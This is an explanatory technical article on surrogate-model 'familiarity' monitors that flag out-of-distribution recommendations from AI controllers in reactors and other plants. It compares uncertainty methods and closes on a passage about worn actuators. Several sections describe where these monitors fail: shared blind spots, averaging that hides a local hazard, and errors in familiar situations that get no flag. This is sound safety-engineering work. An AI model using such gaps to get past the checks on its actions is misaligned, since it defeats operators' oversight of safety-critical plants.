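# Surrogate-model familiarity as an out-of-distribution check on autonomous agents in safety-critical control

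## What is a familiarity monitor, and what does it leave to the agent?

A familiarity monitor is a warning system that runs beside an automated controller and estimates how closely the current situation resembles a set of training data. The controller, or agent, chooses or recommends control actions. It may be a reinforcement-learning policy (a program that learned to act by trial and error, usually in simulation), a language model, or another automated decision-maker. The monitor relies on a surrogate, a fast learned model that approximates a plant or its simulator. Engineers train surrogates because full physics simulators are often too slow to run during operation. Many surrogates estimate their own uncertainty with each prediction, and a high value suggests that the training data contain little that resembles the current case. The monitor then flags the agent's recommendation as possibly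 unreliable, but the surrogate does not choose control actions. Such monitors are well suited to reactors, fusion devices, chemical plants, accelerators and robots, where a wrong action can be expensive or dangerous.

### One cycle of the loop

One example is a partial loss of coolant flow in a nuclear reactor. In *Development and Assessment of a Nearly Autonomous Management and Control System*, Lin, Athe and colleagues (2020) simulated this accident in EBR-II, an experimental reactor in which two pumps drive liquid sodium through the core. A malfunction slows pump 1 to half its speed over 50 seconds. The peak temperature along the centre of the fuel must stay below 685 °C, but in this study no sensor can measure it. If nobody acts, the temperature reaches 698.8 °C about 53 seconds after the fault begins. The remedy is to speed up pump 2.

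Now let an agent recommend the speed of pump 2, and put a separate surrogate beside it. One cycle runs as follows.

1. Ten seconds into the accident, sensors report the sodium temperature at three places, in the chambers above and below the core.
2. The agent takes in these readings and recommends running pump 2 at 150% of its normal speed, at once.
3. The surrogate takes in the same readings and the proposed pump speed. It predicts a peak fuel temperature of, say, 664 °C, with an uncertainty of 4 °C.
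4. The monitor compares the uncertainty with a threshold that the engineers fixed beforehand, say 10 °C.
5. Since 4 is less than 10, no flag goes up. Had pump 1 been failing much faster than in any training run, the uncertainty might have been 25 °C, and the monitor would have flagged the recommendation.
6. Pump 2 speeds up, and the next set of readings starts the next cycle.

(The uncertainties and the threshold are invented for illustration.) The agent maps readings *x* to an action *a*, the surrogate returns a prediction *m(x, a)* and an uncertainty *u(x, a)*, and the monitor raises a flag when *u(x, a)* exceeds a threshold *τ*. This comparison does not use the predicted temperature. An engineer could add a second rule that rejects any action with a predicted peak above 685 °C, but that rule would check the safety of the outcome and would be only as reliable as the prediction.

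In NAMAC, the system that Lin and colleagues built, the surrogates themselves produce the advice. One neural network infers the fuel temperature from the sodium readings, another predicts the peak for each candidate action, and the system recommends the action with the widest margin below the limit. It predicted a peak of 664.1 °C for the 150% setting, and the simulated reactor peaked at 655.5 °C. NAMAC's safeguard uses a residual, the difference between what a surrogate predicted and what was then measured, and the system has no uncertainty threshold. Because the fuel temperature can't be measured, the residual is calculated from the inferred value instead. The residual is available only after pump 2 has changed speed, whereas the surrogate's uncertainty is available before the change.

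### Why look outside the agent?

A learned controller returns an action for any input, because its neural network performs the same arithmetic whether or not the input resembles the training data. An output such as "150%" therefore doesn't show whether the input was familiar.

Lee, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Physical AI Toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems*, ran into this problem with a language model for reactor control. They trained a small model (360 million parameters) on up to 100,000 simulated manoeuvres, each written as a string of numbers giving the starting power, the target power, and six settings that move two banks of control rods. Over 2,000 new simulator runs, the version with the most training data brought the reactor within 5% of the target power 97.4% of the time and never missed by more than 10%. But the model produces only point predictions,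 and Lee and colleagues say operators cannot tell its confident proposals from uncertain extrapolations. They claim good performance on the task and robustness across the cases they sampled, but not safety in deployment, which would also require handling sensor faults, worn actuators and other conditions the simulation left out.

An extrapolation can go unnoticed when the agent's input omits a relevant variable. In their main experiments, the rods always started from the same positions, and the agent's input did not include those positions. If the rods started elsewhere, the agent would receive the same numbers and produce the same output, which could easily be wrong. A variant trained with the starting positions as input moved the second bank alone in 79.6% of runs from the usual start, but in only 47.1% of runs from a mirrored start. A surrogate with rod positions among its inputs could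 detect a difference that the original agent cannot detect.

Lee and colleagues propose building uncertainty estimates into the language model itself. In *GURU*, which describes their company's system for automating engineering work, Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) argue that a model's own confidence is useful evidence but cannot serve as an independent check. The model can be confidently wrong under unfamiliar conditions, because the gaps that cause its errors also affect its confidence.

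The objection applies to a surrogate too, though with less force. A surrogate is also a learned model, and if it was trained on the same simulator runs as the agent, any gap in those runs affects both. But the surrogate has its own inputs and task, so its errors need not coincide with the agent's. Grosvenor and colleagues want final decisions to be based on validated physics and every consequential action to be independently checked. A familiarity monitor provides neither, but it falls under another of their requirements, the explicit handling of unfamiliar inputs and uncertainty.

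In their review of the field, *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) call a detector inside the model it checks a "filter" and a separate algorithm around the model a "wrapper". The surrogate is a wrapper. A filter takes less computation to run, but how well it works depends on the model.

### What counts as unfamiliar

A surrogate model's predictions can be uncertain because the data are noisy (aleatoric uncertainty) or because the model lacks data or knowledge (epistemic uncertainty). More data could reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty. If a thermocouple jitters by two degrees, for example, predictions from its readings stay imprecise however many runs the surrogate has trained on. Only high epistemic uncertainty indicates low familiarity, so a monitor that combined the two would raise false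 alarms in a noisy regime that the training data cover well. Engineers therefore try to isolate the epistemic part, for instance by measuring how much several separately trained models disagree.

An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it is unlike the data used to train a given model, so the term is only complete when the model and dataset are named. Hodge and colleagues distinguish this from being outside the operating domain, the range of conditions for which the designers mean to assure the system. In their example of a traffic-sign detector for European cars, a Chinese sign is outside the operating domain, while a rare European sign is inside it but may still be OOD if the detector's training images hardly include it.

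NAMAC has the same kind of gap. Its design range covers pumps that fail at many different rates, but all 1,024 training runs used a single rate and varied only the response of pump 2. The networks therefore have no data on a pump that fails five times as fast, which is within the design range.

A plant can depart from its training data in two ways:

- In a state shift, the plant enters conditions that are rare or absent in the data, such as that faster pump failure. The physics is unchanged.
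- In a dynamics shift, the plant responds differently to the same state and action. If pump 2 has a worn impeller, 150% speed no longer delivers the flow it used to.

Statisticians similarly distinguish covariate shift, a change in the input distribution *p(x)*, from concept shift, a change in the relation between inputs and outputs, *p(y|x)*. For reinforcement learning, Hodge and colleagues report a division into sensory shifts, which change what the agent observes, and semantic shifts, which change how the environment behaves, as when a car's tyres lose grip. Semantic shifts correspond closely to dynamics shifts. Sensory shifts overlap with state shifts but also include changes to the sensors themselves.

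The distinction matters because *u(x, a)* depends only on the readings and the proposed action. Suppose pump 2 wore down last month but has run at normal speed since, with no visible effect. Ten seconds into the accident, the sodium temperatures are the same as they would be with a healthy pump, so the surrogate returns the same 4 °C and the monitor raises no flag.

### Counting the monitor's errors

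A false alarm is a flag on a sound recommendation, and a miss is an unreliable recommendation that isn't flagged. The original papers don't all label errors this way. Lin and colleagues treat "safe" as the positive result, so their "false positive" is an action that the system predicted to be safe but that turned out to be unsafe, which in alarm terms would be a false negative, or miss.

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses, so a single pair of error rates describes only one setting of the monitor. Researchers often summarise all settings with the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of bad cases caught against the share of good cases wrongly flagged as the threshold moves. The area is the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, with ties counting as half. A value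 of 1 means that every bad case scores higher than every good one, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

Suppose a surrogate model's uncertainties are 9, 14 and 30 °C for three bad recommendations, and 3, 5, 8 and 10 °C for four good ones. The bad recommendation has the higher uncertainty in eleven of the twelve possible pairs, so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92. But a threshold of 10 °C would miss one of the three bad recommendations. A threshold just below 9 °C would catch all three, but would also flag one of the four good ones. Hodge and colleagues therefore advise developers to write the requirement as a permitted false-alarm rate at a stated detection rate.

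An AUROC also depends on which cases the experimenters counted as "bad". Often these are inputs drawn from a different dataset, which are easy to label. But an operator cares about whether the agent's action failed, and a monitor can score well at detecting inputs from another dataset and poorly at detecting failed actions.

### Advisory and switching monitors

An advisory monitor issues warnings but cannot take control from the agent. In the example, a warning appears in the control room, and the command to pump 2 stays in effect until an operator withdraws it. A switching monitor hands control to a backup controller when its signal crosses the threshold.

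The switching kind descends from the Simplex architecture, which Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) presented in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* as a way to upgrade control software while a plant keeps running, even if the new software contains errors. A simple, trusted controller stands ready while the new one works. In demonstrations, they invited the audience to plant bugs in software that balanced an inverted pendulum, and the bugs could not make the balancing worse. Sha later wrote in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* that the system should reject a command that might lead to instability and otherwise give it the benefit of the doubt. He cites the Boeing 777, whose elaborate flight controller should keep the aircraft within the range that a simpler controller, derived from the 747, can stabilise.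 Engineers now apply the same pattern with a neural network as the untrusted controller, as in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025).

In the early designs, the decision to switch depended only on the plant's physical state, as *S3A* (2012) points out. A familiarity threshold instead tests whether the situation resembles the training data, so it can miss a dangerous state or flag a harmless one. The 50-second pump failure is heading for a dangerous 698.8 °C but is well within NAMAC's training data, while a slower, fairly harmless failure falls outside it. A Simplex design also has to switch early enough for the backup to recover the plant, and a familiarity signal doesn't indicate how much time is left.

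A false alarm from an advisory monitor takes up an operator's attention, and too many of them teach operators to ignore the flags. A false alarm from a switching monitor disengages a sound controller, which in a reactor may mean an emergency shutdown. The distinction between the two types is sometimes unclear in practice. Lin and colleagues first describe their residual check as alerting the operator and recommending a shutdown, but in the coupled simulation the check sends the shutdown signal itself.

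### Three claims that are easy to confuse

A flag from the monitor means only that the surrogate is uncertain. Concluding that the situation is new, and then that the agent has made a mistake, requires two further inferences, either of which can be wrong. Hodge and colleagues likewise list anomalous inputs, model uncertainty and unsafe outputs as separate things to detect.

A surrogate may be uncertain in a situation that is not new, either because it trained poorly in that region despite ample data or because noise affected its uncertainty estimate. A surrogate also sometimes extrapolates confidently to conditions absent from its training data. "New" here means new to the surrogate, and the agent may have trained on other data that cover the situation well.

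An unfamiliar situation also doesn't mean the agent is wrong. Lin and colleagues tested NAMAC on pump failures slower than any in its training data, and it mostly predicted correctly whether its advice would keep the fuel below the limit. The errors they describe were on the cautious side, so flags on that advice would have been mostly false alarms. On faster failures, also outside the training data, NAMAC predicted a safe outcome in a significant share of the unsafe cases (the residual check was off for this test). Flags would have been useful there, but familiarity alone doesn't distinguish these failures from the slower ones.

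The agent can also be wrong in familiar situations. In the reactor-control experiments of Lee and colleagues, the best model chose to move both rod banks simultaneously in 75 of its 2,000 test runs, and only 23 of those 75 ended within 5% of the target power. The other 52 were its only failures at that tolerance. Yet the requests came from the same distribution as the training data, and both banks moved together in about 30% of the training examples. There is no obvious reason why a surrogate trained on those examples would have reported high uncertainty, and without a flag the agent still chooses the rod movement.

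## How does a surrogate model measure familiarity?

Like the agent, an ordinary surrogate doesn't indicate how familiar its input is. The two broad ways to measure familiarity are to estimate how tightly the training data constrain the prediction and to compare the input with the training inputs. Both give a score that should be low near the training data and high away from them. In the formulas below, *x* stands for the sensor readings and the proposed action together.

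### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble is a set of separately trained networks that all predict the same quantity. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, set out the usual recipe. Each network starts from its own random weights, receives the same data in its own random order, and outputs a mean *μ* and a variance *σ²* that estimates the noise. For *M* networks, the variance of the combined prediction is

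*total variance = average of the σₘ² + variance of the μₘ*

The average of the noise estimates is the aleatoric part. The variance of the means is the epistemic part, and its square root serves as the familiarity signal:

*u(x) = √[ (1/M) Σ (μₘ(x) − μ̄(x))² ]*

Suppose five members predict 640, 642, 641, 639 and 643 °C. Their mean is 641 °C and *u* is about 1.4 °C. For a second input they predict 610, 655, 700, 630 and 680 °C, so the mean is 655 °C and *u* is about 32.6 °C. With a threshold of 10 °C on *u*, the monitor flags only the second input. If noisy thermocouples led every member to estimate a noise of 12 °C for the first input, its total uncertainty would be √(144 + 2), or about 12.1 °C, and a monitor that applied the same threshold to total uncertainty would raise a false alarm.

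Members agree near the training data because training fits each of them to those data. Many curves fit the data equally well but differ elsewhere. The random starting weights lead the members to different curves, so their predictions can spread apart away from the data.

The members may still agree on unfamiliar inputs, though, because they share an architecture, a training method and a dataset, and so may extrapolate alike. For example, networks built from the common ReLU unit compute piecewise linear functions, and far enough beyond the data each one continues in a straight line. If the data near the edge determine the slope well, five members can follow nearly the same line past the coolant's boiling point, where the linear relationship no longer holds. *u* would then stay small even though all five predictions were wrong.

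An ensemble of *M* networks takes *M* times as much computation to train and run as a single network, although the members can run in parallel. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommend five members by default. They found that random starting weights and shuffled data made the members differ enough. Training each member on its own random resample of the data, which contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, made the results worse.

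### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout switches off randomly chosen neurons at each step of training, which helps prevent a network from overfitting. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving it on afterwards. The surrogate processes the same input *T* times, each time with different neurons off, and the spread of the outputs *ŷₜ* measures the uncertainty:

*variance(x) = 1/τ + (1/T) Σ ŷₜ(x)² − ȳ(x)²*

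The term 1/τ is a noise level, the same for every input, so it doesn't change which inputs look most uncertain. The method needs only one trained network, and the *T* passes can run at the same time.

Monte Carlo dropout typically fails by producing a spread that hardly changes where there are no training data. In *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025) trained small dropout networks on 15, 50 or 150 points from a wavy curve, leaving a gap in the middle. They compared these networks with a Gaussian process and a Bayesian neural network, which has probability distributions in place of fixed weights. The uncertainty estimates from both of those methods grew in the gap and beyond the ends of the data, while the dropout band kept about the same width. On a two-dimensional surface with a hole in the data, the dropout network made large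 errors inside the hole, but its variance did not rise there.

All the thinned networks come from one set of trained weights, and the engineer chooses the dropout rate. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had already objected that a sensible measure of uncertainty about the model has to depend on the data, which a dropout rate fixed in advance does not. When Djupskås and colleagues pooled networks trained from different random starts, the uncertainty did widen in the gap, but this method is an ensemble and requires training several networks.

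The evidence is mixed. Gal and Ghahramani trained much larger networks on the carbon dioxide record from Mauna Loa and found high dropout uncertainty at a point far from the data. Djupskås and colleagues accept that more experiments are needed before anyone rejects the method outright. Until then, an engineer who wants to use dropout should remove a block of training data and check that the uncertainty rises there.

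In the review *Uncertainty Quantification for Data-Driven Machine Learning Models in Nuclear Engineering Applications*, Wu, Moloko and colleagues (2025) found that dropout gave a nearly constant uncertainty band on a test curve, while an ensemble closely followed the true uncertainty. Their 1,000 data points covered the whole range evenly and only the noise varied, so the test shows that the ensemble tracked noise well but gives little information about how either method responds to unfamiliar inputs.

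### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process assumes that nearby inputs have similar outputs. A function called the kernel, *k(x, x′)*, sets how quickly that similarity fades with distance. The variance at a new input is

*u²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k(x)*

Here *k(x, x)* is the variance before any data arrive, *k(x)* lists the similarities between the new input and each training input, *K* holds the similarities among the training inputs, *σ²* is the noise variance and *I* is the identity matrix. The subtracted term is how much the data reduce the variance. The formula doesn't include the measured outputs, so once the kernel is fixed, the variance depends only on where the training inputs lie, which makes it close to a pure measure of familiarity.

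In an invented example, a surrogate model has a single noise-free training run with the pump at 150% speed, a starting uncertainty of 30 °C, and a bell-shaped kernel with a length scale of 20 percentage points. The uncertainty is zero at 150%, about 14 °C at 160%, and almost the full 30 °C at 190%. Beyond that it barely changes, so it can't be used to tell an unusual input from an extremely unusual one.

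The result depends heavily on the length scale. If the engineer had chosen 80 points, the uncertainty at 160% would be under 4 °C and a threshold of 10 °C would raise no flag. The method is also hard to compute for large datasets, because *K* has a row and a column for every training sample. The work of inverting it grows with the cube of the number of samples, and the work of computing each new variance grows with the square. Large datasets therefore need an approximation, a subset of the samples, or both.

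Gaussian processes do well on a test that some neural methods fail. *The Peril of Popular Deep Learning Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2021) describes a test of several models trained on handwritten zeros and ones, using images that blend a zero and a one in varying proportions. Every method was uncertain about images halfway between the two digits. This can look like sensitivity to unfamiliar data, but a classifier is naturally unsure near the boundary between its classes. When the images continued along the same line past the pure zero and the pure one, the Gaussian process became uncertain again, while the dropout network and two Bayesian networks remained confident.

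### Evidential networks

An evidential network produces its uncertainty in a single pass. The usual version for regression outputs four numbers: a prediction *γ* and three others, *ν*, *α* and *β*, that describe the uncertainty around it. They give

*aleatoric variance = β / (α − 1)*

*epistemic variance = β / [ν (α − 1)]*

The epistemic variance is the noise variance divided by *ν*, which acts like a count of supporting observations. If the noise has a standard deviation of 6 °C and *ν* is 20, the epistemic standard deviation is about 1.3 °C. It rises to about 35 °C if *ν* falls to 0.03.

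But *ν* is an output the network learns, not a real count, so in an unfamiliar region the network extrapolates it just as it extrapolates the temperature. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* that the epistemic uncertainty of existing evidential methods does not vanish even with infinite data. They concluded that where these methods work in practice, they do so despite poor uncertainty estimates. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) found in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* that the values are relative rather than absolute. A monitor can still use them to rank inputs, but an uncertainty reading of "10 °C" from such a network does not necessarily mean a likely error of ten degrees.

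### Distance to the training data

A monitor can also skip the prediction and measure how far the input lies from the training inputs. The Mahalanobis distance allows for the spread of each reading and for readings that move together:

*D(x) = √[ (x − m)ᵀ C⁻¹ (x − m) ]*

where *m* is the mean of the training inputs and *C* is their covariance matrix. Imagine two thermometers that normally rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. If both read one standard deviation above average, the distance is about 1.0. If one reads that much above and the other that much below, it is about 4.5, because the combination is rare even though each reading is ordinary.

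The calculation takes very little computing power, but it measures every distance from a single centre. If half the training runs used a pump speed of 100% and half used 150%, a speed of 125% would have a distance of zero, even though no run came near it.

LADDR, a method from North Carolina State University and Idaho National Laboratory (INL), avoids this by measuring the distance to the nearest training sample. Chen, Dinh and Bao (2023), in *Dynamic Model Agnostic Reliability Evaluation of Machine-Learning Models*, convert that distance into a "relative reliability" between 0 and 1:

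*R(x) = exp(−2D)*

*D* has the same form as the Mahalanobis distance, except that the nearest sample replaces the mean and engineers choose the scale for each variable. They set this scale with an "extrapolation diameter", the width of the region around a sample where reliability stays above 20%. If each variable runs from 0 to 1 and the diameter is 0.36, reliability falls to 20% at a distance of 0.18 from the sample and is about 45% at half that distance. Each check requires a search through the stored training data.

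Chen and colleagues tested LADDR on a network that predicts the peak fuel temperature in EBR-II, the sodium-cooled reactor from the NAMAC study. They deliberately trained the network poorly so that it would make plenty of errors, and counted a prediction as correct if it was within 10 °C. LADDR rejected predictions with a reliability below 0.5. In accidents like those in the training set, where pump 1 slowed to between about 52% and 100% of its normal speed, it rejected 4,084 of the 4,719 wrong predictions (87%) and 931 of the 14,756 correct ones (6%). In accidents absent from training, where the pump fell below 39%, it rejected 3,487 of 3,887 wrong predictions (90%), but also 3,783 of 10,648 correct ones (36%).

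More than half of the rejections in the unseen accidents were therefore false alarms. The network was correct about 73% of the time in those accidents, compared with 76% in the familiar ones, so its predictions were only slightly worse even though the situations were much less familiar.

The detection rate is high in the familiar accidents because LADDR compares three values with the stored training samples: the temperature above the core, the coolant flow, and the predicted fuel temperature. A wrong prediction for a familiar input is far from every stored sample, so LADDR can reject it. A score based only on the inputs would miss these errors. The check works well with three variables, but Chen and colleagues had not tried more. With dozens of variables, even ordinary inputs tend to lie far from their nearest neighbour.

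### Reconstruction error and density

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an input to a few numbers and then restores it. Trained on normal operation, it learns to restore normal readings accurately, so the size of its error can serve as a familiarity signal:

*u(x) = ‖x − restored(x)‖²*

Computing the error takes one pass through the network. The method's weakness is that an autoencoder trained on complicated signals may reconstruct simple ones just as well, so a flat line from a stuck sensor could have a very small error.

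Density models estimate the probability density *p(x)* of the training inputs, and a monitor can use −log *p(x)* as its signal. However, a density model can rate foreign data as more likely than new data of the kind it was trained on. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a density model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested it on photographs of house numbers. New animal and vehicle photographs averaged 3.464 bits per dimension and the house numbers 2.389, where a lower figure means a more likely image. Over the 3,072 values in each image, the house numbers scored about 3,300 bits lower. Two other kinds of density model gave the same result, but a model trained on house numbers did not rate the animals and vehicles as more likely.

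In a follow-up, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed an explanation. With many variables, the point of highest density can be unlike any real sample. If 1,000 sensor channels each vary independently around an average, the most likely reading has every channel exactly at its average, but a real reading lies about 32 standard deviations from that point because the small deviations add up. A data feed frozen at the averages would therefore get the best possible density score. The remedy is to flag inputs with unusually high density as well as those with unusually low density, which detected the foreign images in several of the difficult cases. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) notes that the problem is worst when the foreign data are simpler than the training data, which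 in a plant would include frozen or heavily smoothed signals.

### Random network distillation

Random network distillation uses two networks. One has random weights that never change. The other trains to copy its output on the training inputs, and the copying error is the signal:

*u(x) = ‖copy(x) − random(x)‖²*

The copy should be accurate on familiar inputs and inaccurate elsewhere. Each reading takes only two passes. Researchers originally used the method to reward reinforcement-learning agents for exploring new states. In *A Decision Metric for the Use of a Deep Reinforcement Learning Policy*, Selby and Staley (2022) adapted it to monitor an agent after training. They trained an agent to play the video game Breakout on a black background, then gradually lightened the background.

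The ordinary version reacted only when the change was severe, probably because the copy had learned the random network so well that it still matched it on new inputs. Selby and Staley therefore passed the random network's output through a sine function so that it varied faster and was harder to extrapolate. With a well-chosen frequency, the signal detected a background of 15 on the 0-to-255 grey scale within 50 time steps. The frequency acts much like a Gaussian process's length scale, and a poor choice makes the monitor insensitive.

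### Five methods on one flow surrogate

Researchers have mostly tested these methods separately. *Comparison of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ebert, Catalan Aragall and colleagues, International Conference on Computational Science, 2026) tests five of them on the same surrogate. The surrogate replaces a computationally demanding simulation of molecules inside a larger fluid simulation. An autoencoder compresses the velocity field, and a recurrent network, which processes data in sequence, predicts the next compressed state. The training data came from the regular swirls that form behind a cylinder in a stream.

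The three test sets moved progressively further from that flow:

- the same flow, sampled far downstream, where the swirls have weakened;
- Couette flow, a steady flow between two plates in which speed changes evenly from one plate to the other;
- random numbers with no physical meaning.

The table gives the AUROC for telling each test set from familiar flow.

| Method | Weakened swirls | Couette flow | Random numbers |
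|---|---|---|---|
| **Autoencoder only** | | | |
| Ensemble of six | 0.952 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Gaussian process | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Evidential | 0.615 | 0.718 | 0.783 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.610 | 0.550 | 0.649 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.485 | 0.004 | 0.683 |
| **Autoencoder and recurrent network** | | | |
| Ensemble of six | 0.541 | 0.574 | 0.720 |
| Gaussian process | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
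| Evidential | 0.988 | 0.964 | 0.999 |

The Laplace approximation estimates how much a network's weights could change without greatly worsening its fit to the data, and here it covered at most 30 weights in the last layer. It scored 0.004 on Couette flow, far worse than guessing, because nearly every Couette run got a lower uncertainty than the familiar runs. A monitor using it would have treated the new flow as safer than the familiar one.

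The ensemble's performance collapsed in the full surrogate because Ebert and colleagues trained all the recurrent networks on the output of one autoencoder, then paired them with different autoencoders. The mismatched pairs disagreed even on familiar flow, which masked the extra disagreement on new flow. Training each pair together would probably restore much of the performance, but nobody has tested this yet. Dropout was also at a disadvantage because its rate was set to only 0.001 to preserve accuracy.

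The Gaussian process scored perfectly, but Ebert and colleagues chose its kernel settings by searching for the ones that best separated familiar from unfamiliar data. The scores therefore show how well the method can work when engineers know in advance what kind of shift to expect, and an accident may not resemble any shift they tuned for. The Gaussian process also rated the orderly Couette flow as less familiar than random numbers, and Ebert and colleagues warn that it may flag flows that the surrogate predicts well.

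The Gaussian process and the evidential network ran faster than the ensemble. The ensemble had the lowest prediction error of the five methods, and the evidential network had the highest. A properly paired ensemble and a Gaussian process on compressed inputs are the sensible first choices for a new monitor. The evidential network's results are too uneven to rely on without a test on the plant's own data. On the same shift, they rose from 0.615 to 0.988 when the recurrent network was added.

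### Can something new pass beside something familiar?

A detector may respond to new features, or only to the absence of familiar ones. The difference matters if a new hazard appears while everything else looks normal. Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, argue that the best detectors for image classifiers respond to the absence of familiar features.

Such a classifier computes a set of learned features, which respond to patterns such as fur or wheels, and adds them up with different weights to give each class a score. A low top score is a good sign that an image belongs to no known class. Dietterich and Guyer studied why the top score drops for these images. In one network, images of known classes activated about ten features above a set level, and novel images only about six. They also blurred the main object in each image to find which features depended on it.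 Features that respond to the object's presence accounted for nearly all the variation in novelty scores across 857 novel images.

They also tested three predictions:

- The top class score should beat the Mahalanobis distance, which gives weight to features irrelevant to the class in question. On CIFAR-10 the AUROCs were 0.883 and 0.597.
- Hiding a familiar object should make it look novel. Blurring the known objects cut the AUROC from 0.671 to 0.540.
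- Training on extra classes should help by adding more features. Adding 80 classes raised the AUROC from 0.757 to 0.886.

All three results matched the predictions, but they are not equally strong evidence. A detector of true novelty might also flag a heavily blurred object, since such an object is itself unusual, and extra training classes could help almost any detector. The count of active features and the blurring analysis are better evidence because they show why the score drops.

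Dietterich and Guyer infer from this that an image containing both a familiar and a novel object will pass as familiar, because the familiar object activates all the expected features. They did not test this, though it follows directly from how the top score works. They also expect ensembles to help only modestly unless the members learn different features.

A plant surrogate is a regression network with no class scores, so the exact mechanism is absent. The later results from Ebert and colleagues also suggest that learned features can reflect novelty. Novel inputs bunched together near the centre of the image classifiers' feature space, but in the flow autoencoder the Couette runs lay well apart from the training data, and a distance-based method detected them easily. This difference may arise because an autoencoder has to keep enough information to rebuild its input, whereas a classifier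 can discard anything that doesn't help separate its classes. But Couette flow changes the entire field, so this result doesn't show whether the method would detect a small hazard in an otherwise normal plant.

Averaging can also produce the same blind spot. Ebert and colleagues averaged the uncertainty over the whole velocity field to get one score per run. Suppose the uncertainty is 1.4 °C across 99% of a temperature field and 30 °C in a blocked channel that makes up the remaining 1%. The average is only 1.7 °C, so a threshold of 10 °C would not flag the run. Dietterich and Guyer suggest detecting the objects in an image and scoring each one separately. The equivalent for a plant is to score each region and use the highest value, though noisy regions would then cause more false alarms.

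Weight decay, a common training technique that steadily shrinks weights the data don't support, can also make an ensemble miss a new signal. Suppose a vibration reading was always zero in the training data, so the weights attached to it never affected the outputs. Without weight decay, those weights keep their random starting values, and the members will disagree if vibration later appears. With enough weight decay, the weights shrink to almost zero in every member, so vibration barely changes their outputs and they continue to agree.

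### What PAGER adds to uncertainty

Even an accurate measure of coverage would miss some of a surrogate's errors. Thiagarajan, Narayanaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *PAGER*, illustrate this with a curve that follows *x²* except between 2.25 and 3.01, where it drops by 20. The training data did not cover inputs between 2.2 and 2.7, and in that range their model's predictions were well off although its uncertainty was low. Uncertainty can also be high when predictions are correct, as in LADDR's unseen accidents, where most predictions were correct. Thiagarajan and colleagues conclude that uncertainty is necessary for finding failures but not sufficient.

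PAGER combines uncertainty with a check on whether the new input fits the known relation between inputs and outputs. Both come from one network, trained by a method called anchoring. Instead of *x*, the network *F* receives a random training input *r*, called the anchor, and the difference *x − r*. It learns to give the same prediction for *x* whichever anchor it receives. At run time, the surrogate repeats the prediction with *K* anchors, and the spread is the uncertainty:

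*u(x) = standard deviation of F(rₖ, x − rₖ) over the K anchors*

For the additional check, PAGER reverses the roles. The new input becomes the anchor, and the network predicts the outputs of training samples, whose true values *y* are known:

*s(x) = largest value of |yᵣ − F(x, r − x)| over the training samples r*

A large *s* means the network can't recover known answers when it starts from the new input. About 100 randomly chosen training samples are enough to compute *s*. PAGER sorts inputs into four levels of risk. Low uncertainty with a low or moderate *s* gives the lowest level, and high uncertainty with a high *s* gives the highest. Low uncertainty with a high *s* moves an input up one level, so a confident prediction doesn't automatically get the lowest risk level.

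In a test of predicting how far an image had been rotated, uncertainty alone misjudged the risk of many inputs. Of the inputs it rated as low risk, 13.5% had errors among the largest fifth, and of those it rated as higher risk, 12.5% had errors among the smallest fifth. Using uncertainty and familiarity together reduced these figures to 10.4% and 5.1%. The check takes 1.55 seconds for 1,000 inputs on one graphics processor. A more elaborate version separates moderate from high risk better but takes 40.9 seconds.

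The gains from adding the fast check varied widely across four simple test curves. The share of large errors among low-risk inputs fell from 11.8% to 2.4% on one curve and from 5.4% to zero on another, but only from 5.95% to 5.61% on the curve with the sudden drop, which motivates the method. PAGER sets its risk levels by ranking a batch of test inputs against each other, so some inputs always count as high risk. A control room receives one input at a time, so it would need fixed limits from calibration data.

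Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL) reports that its scientists have begun using PAGER in a project on large physics simulations. When PAGER detects a likely failure in a surrogate, the simulation runs the full physics code for that time step, which may take too long in a live plant.

PAGER and every other score that uses only the training data and the current input cannot detect one kind of error. Suppose two plants behave identically at every training point, but in one of them the coolant boils somewhere between those points. Both plants yield the same training data and therefore the same surrogate. For any given input, the ensemble spread, the distance and both PAGER scores are the same for both plants, even when the prediction is right for one and wrong for the other. The difference appears only in the residual, after the plant has responded.

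## How can a monitor notice changed plant behaviour when the readings look normal?

The familiarity signal does not detect a worn impeller on pump 2, because the wear changes neither the readings at normal speed nor the agent's command. When the agent orders 150% speed, the core cools less than the surrogate predicts.

Because of the wear, the action the plant carries out differs from the one commanded. *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation* (2026) describes worn robots in the same way, giving each joint a health value from 1 for a fully working motor to nearly 0 for a disabled one.

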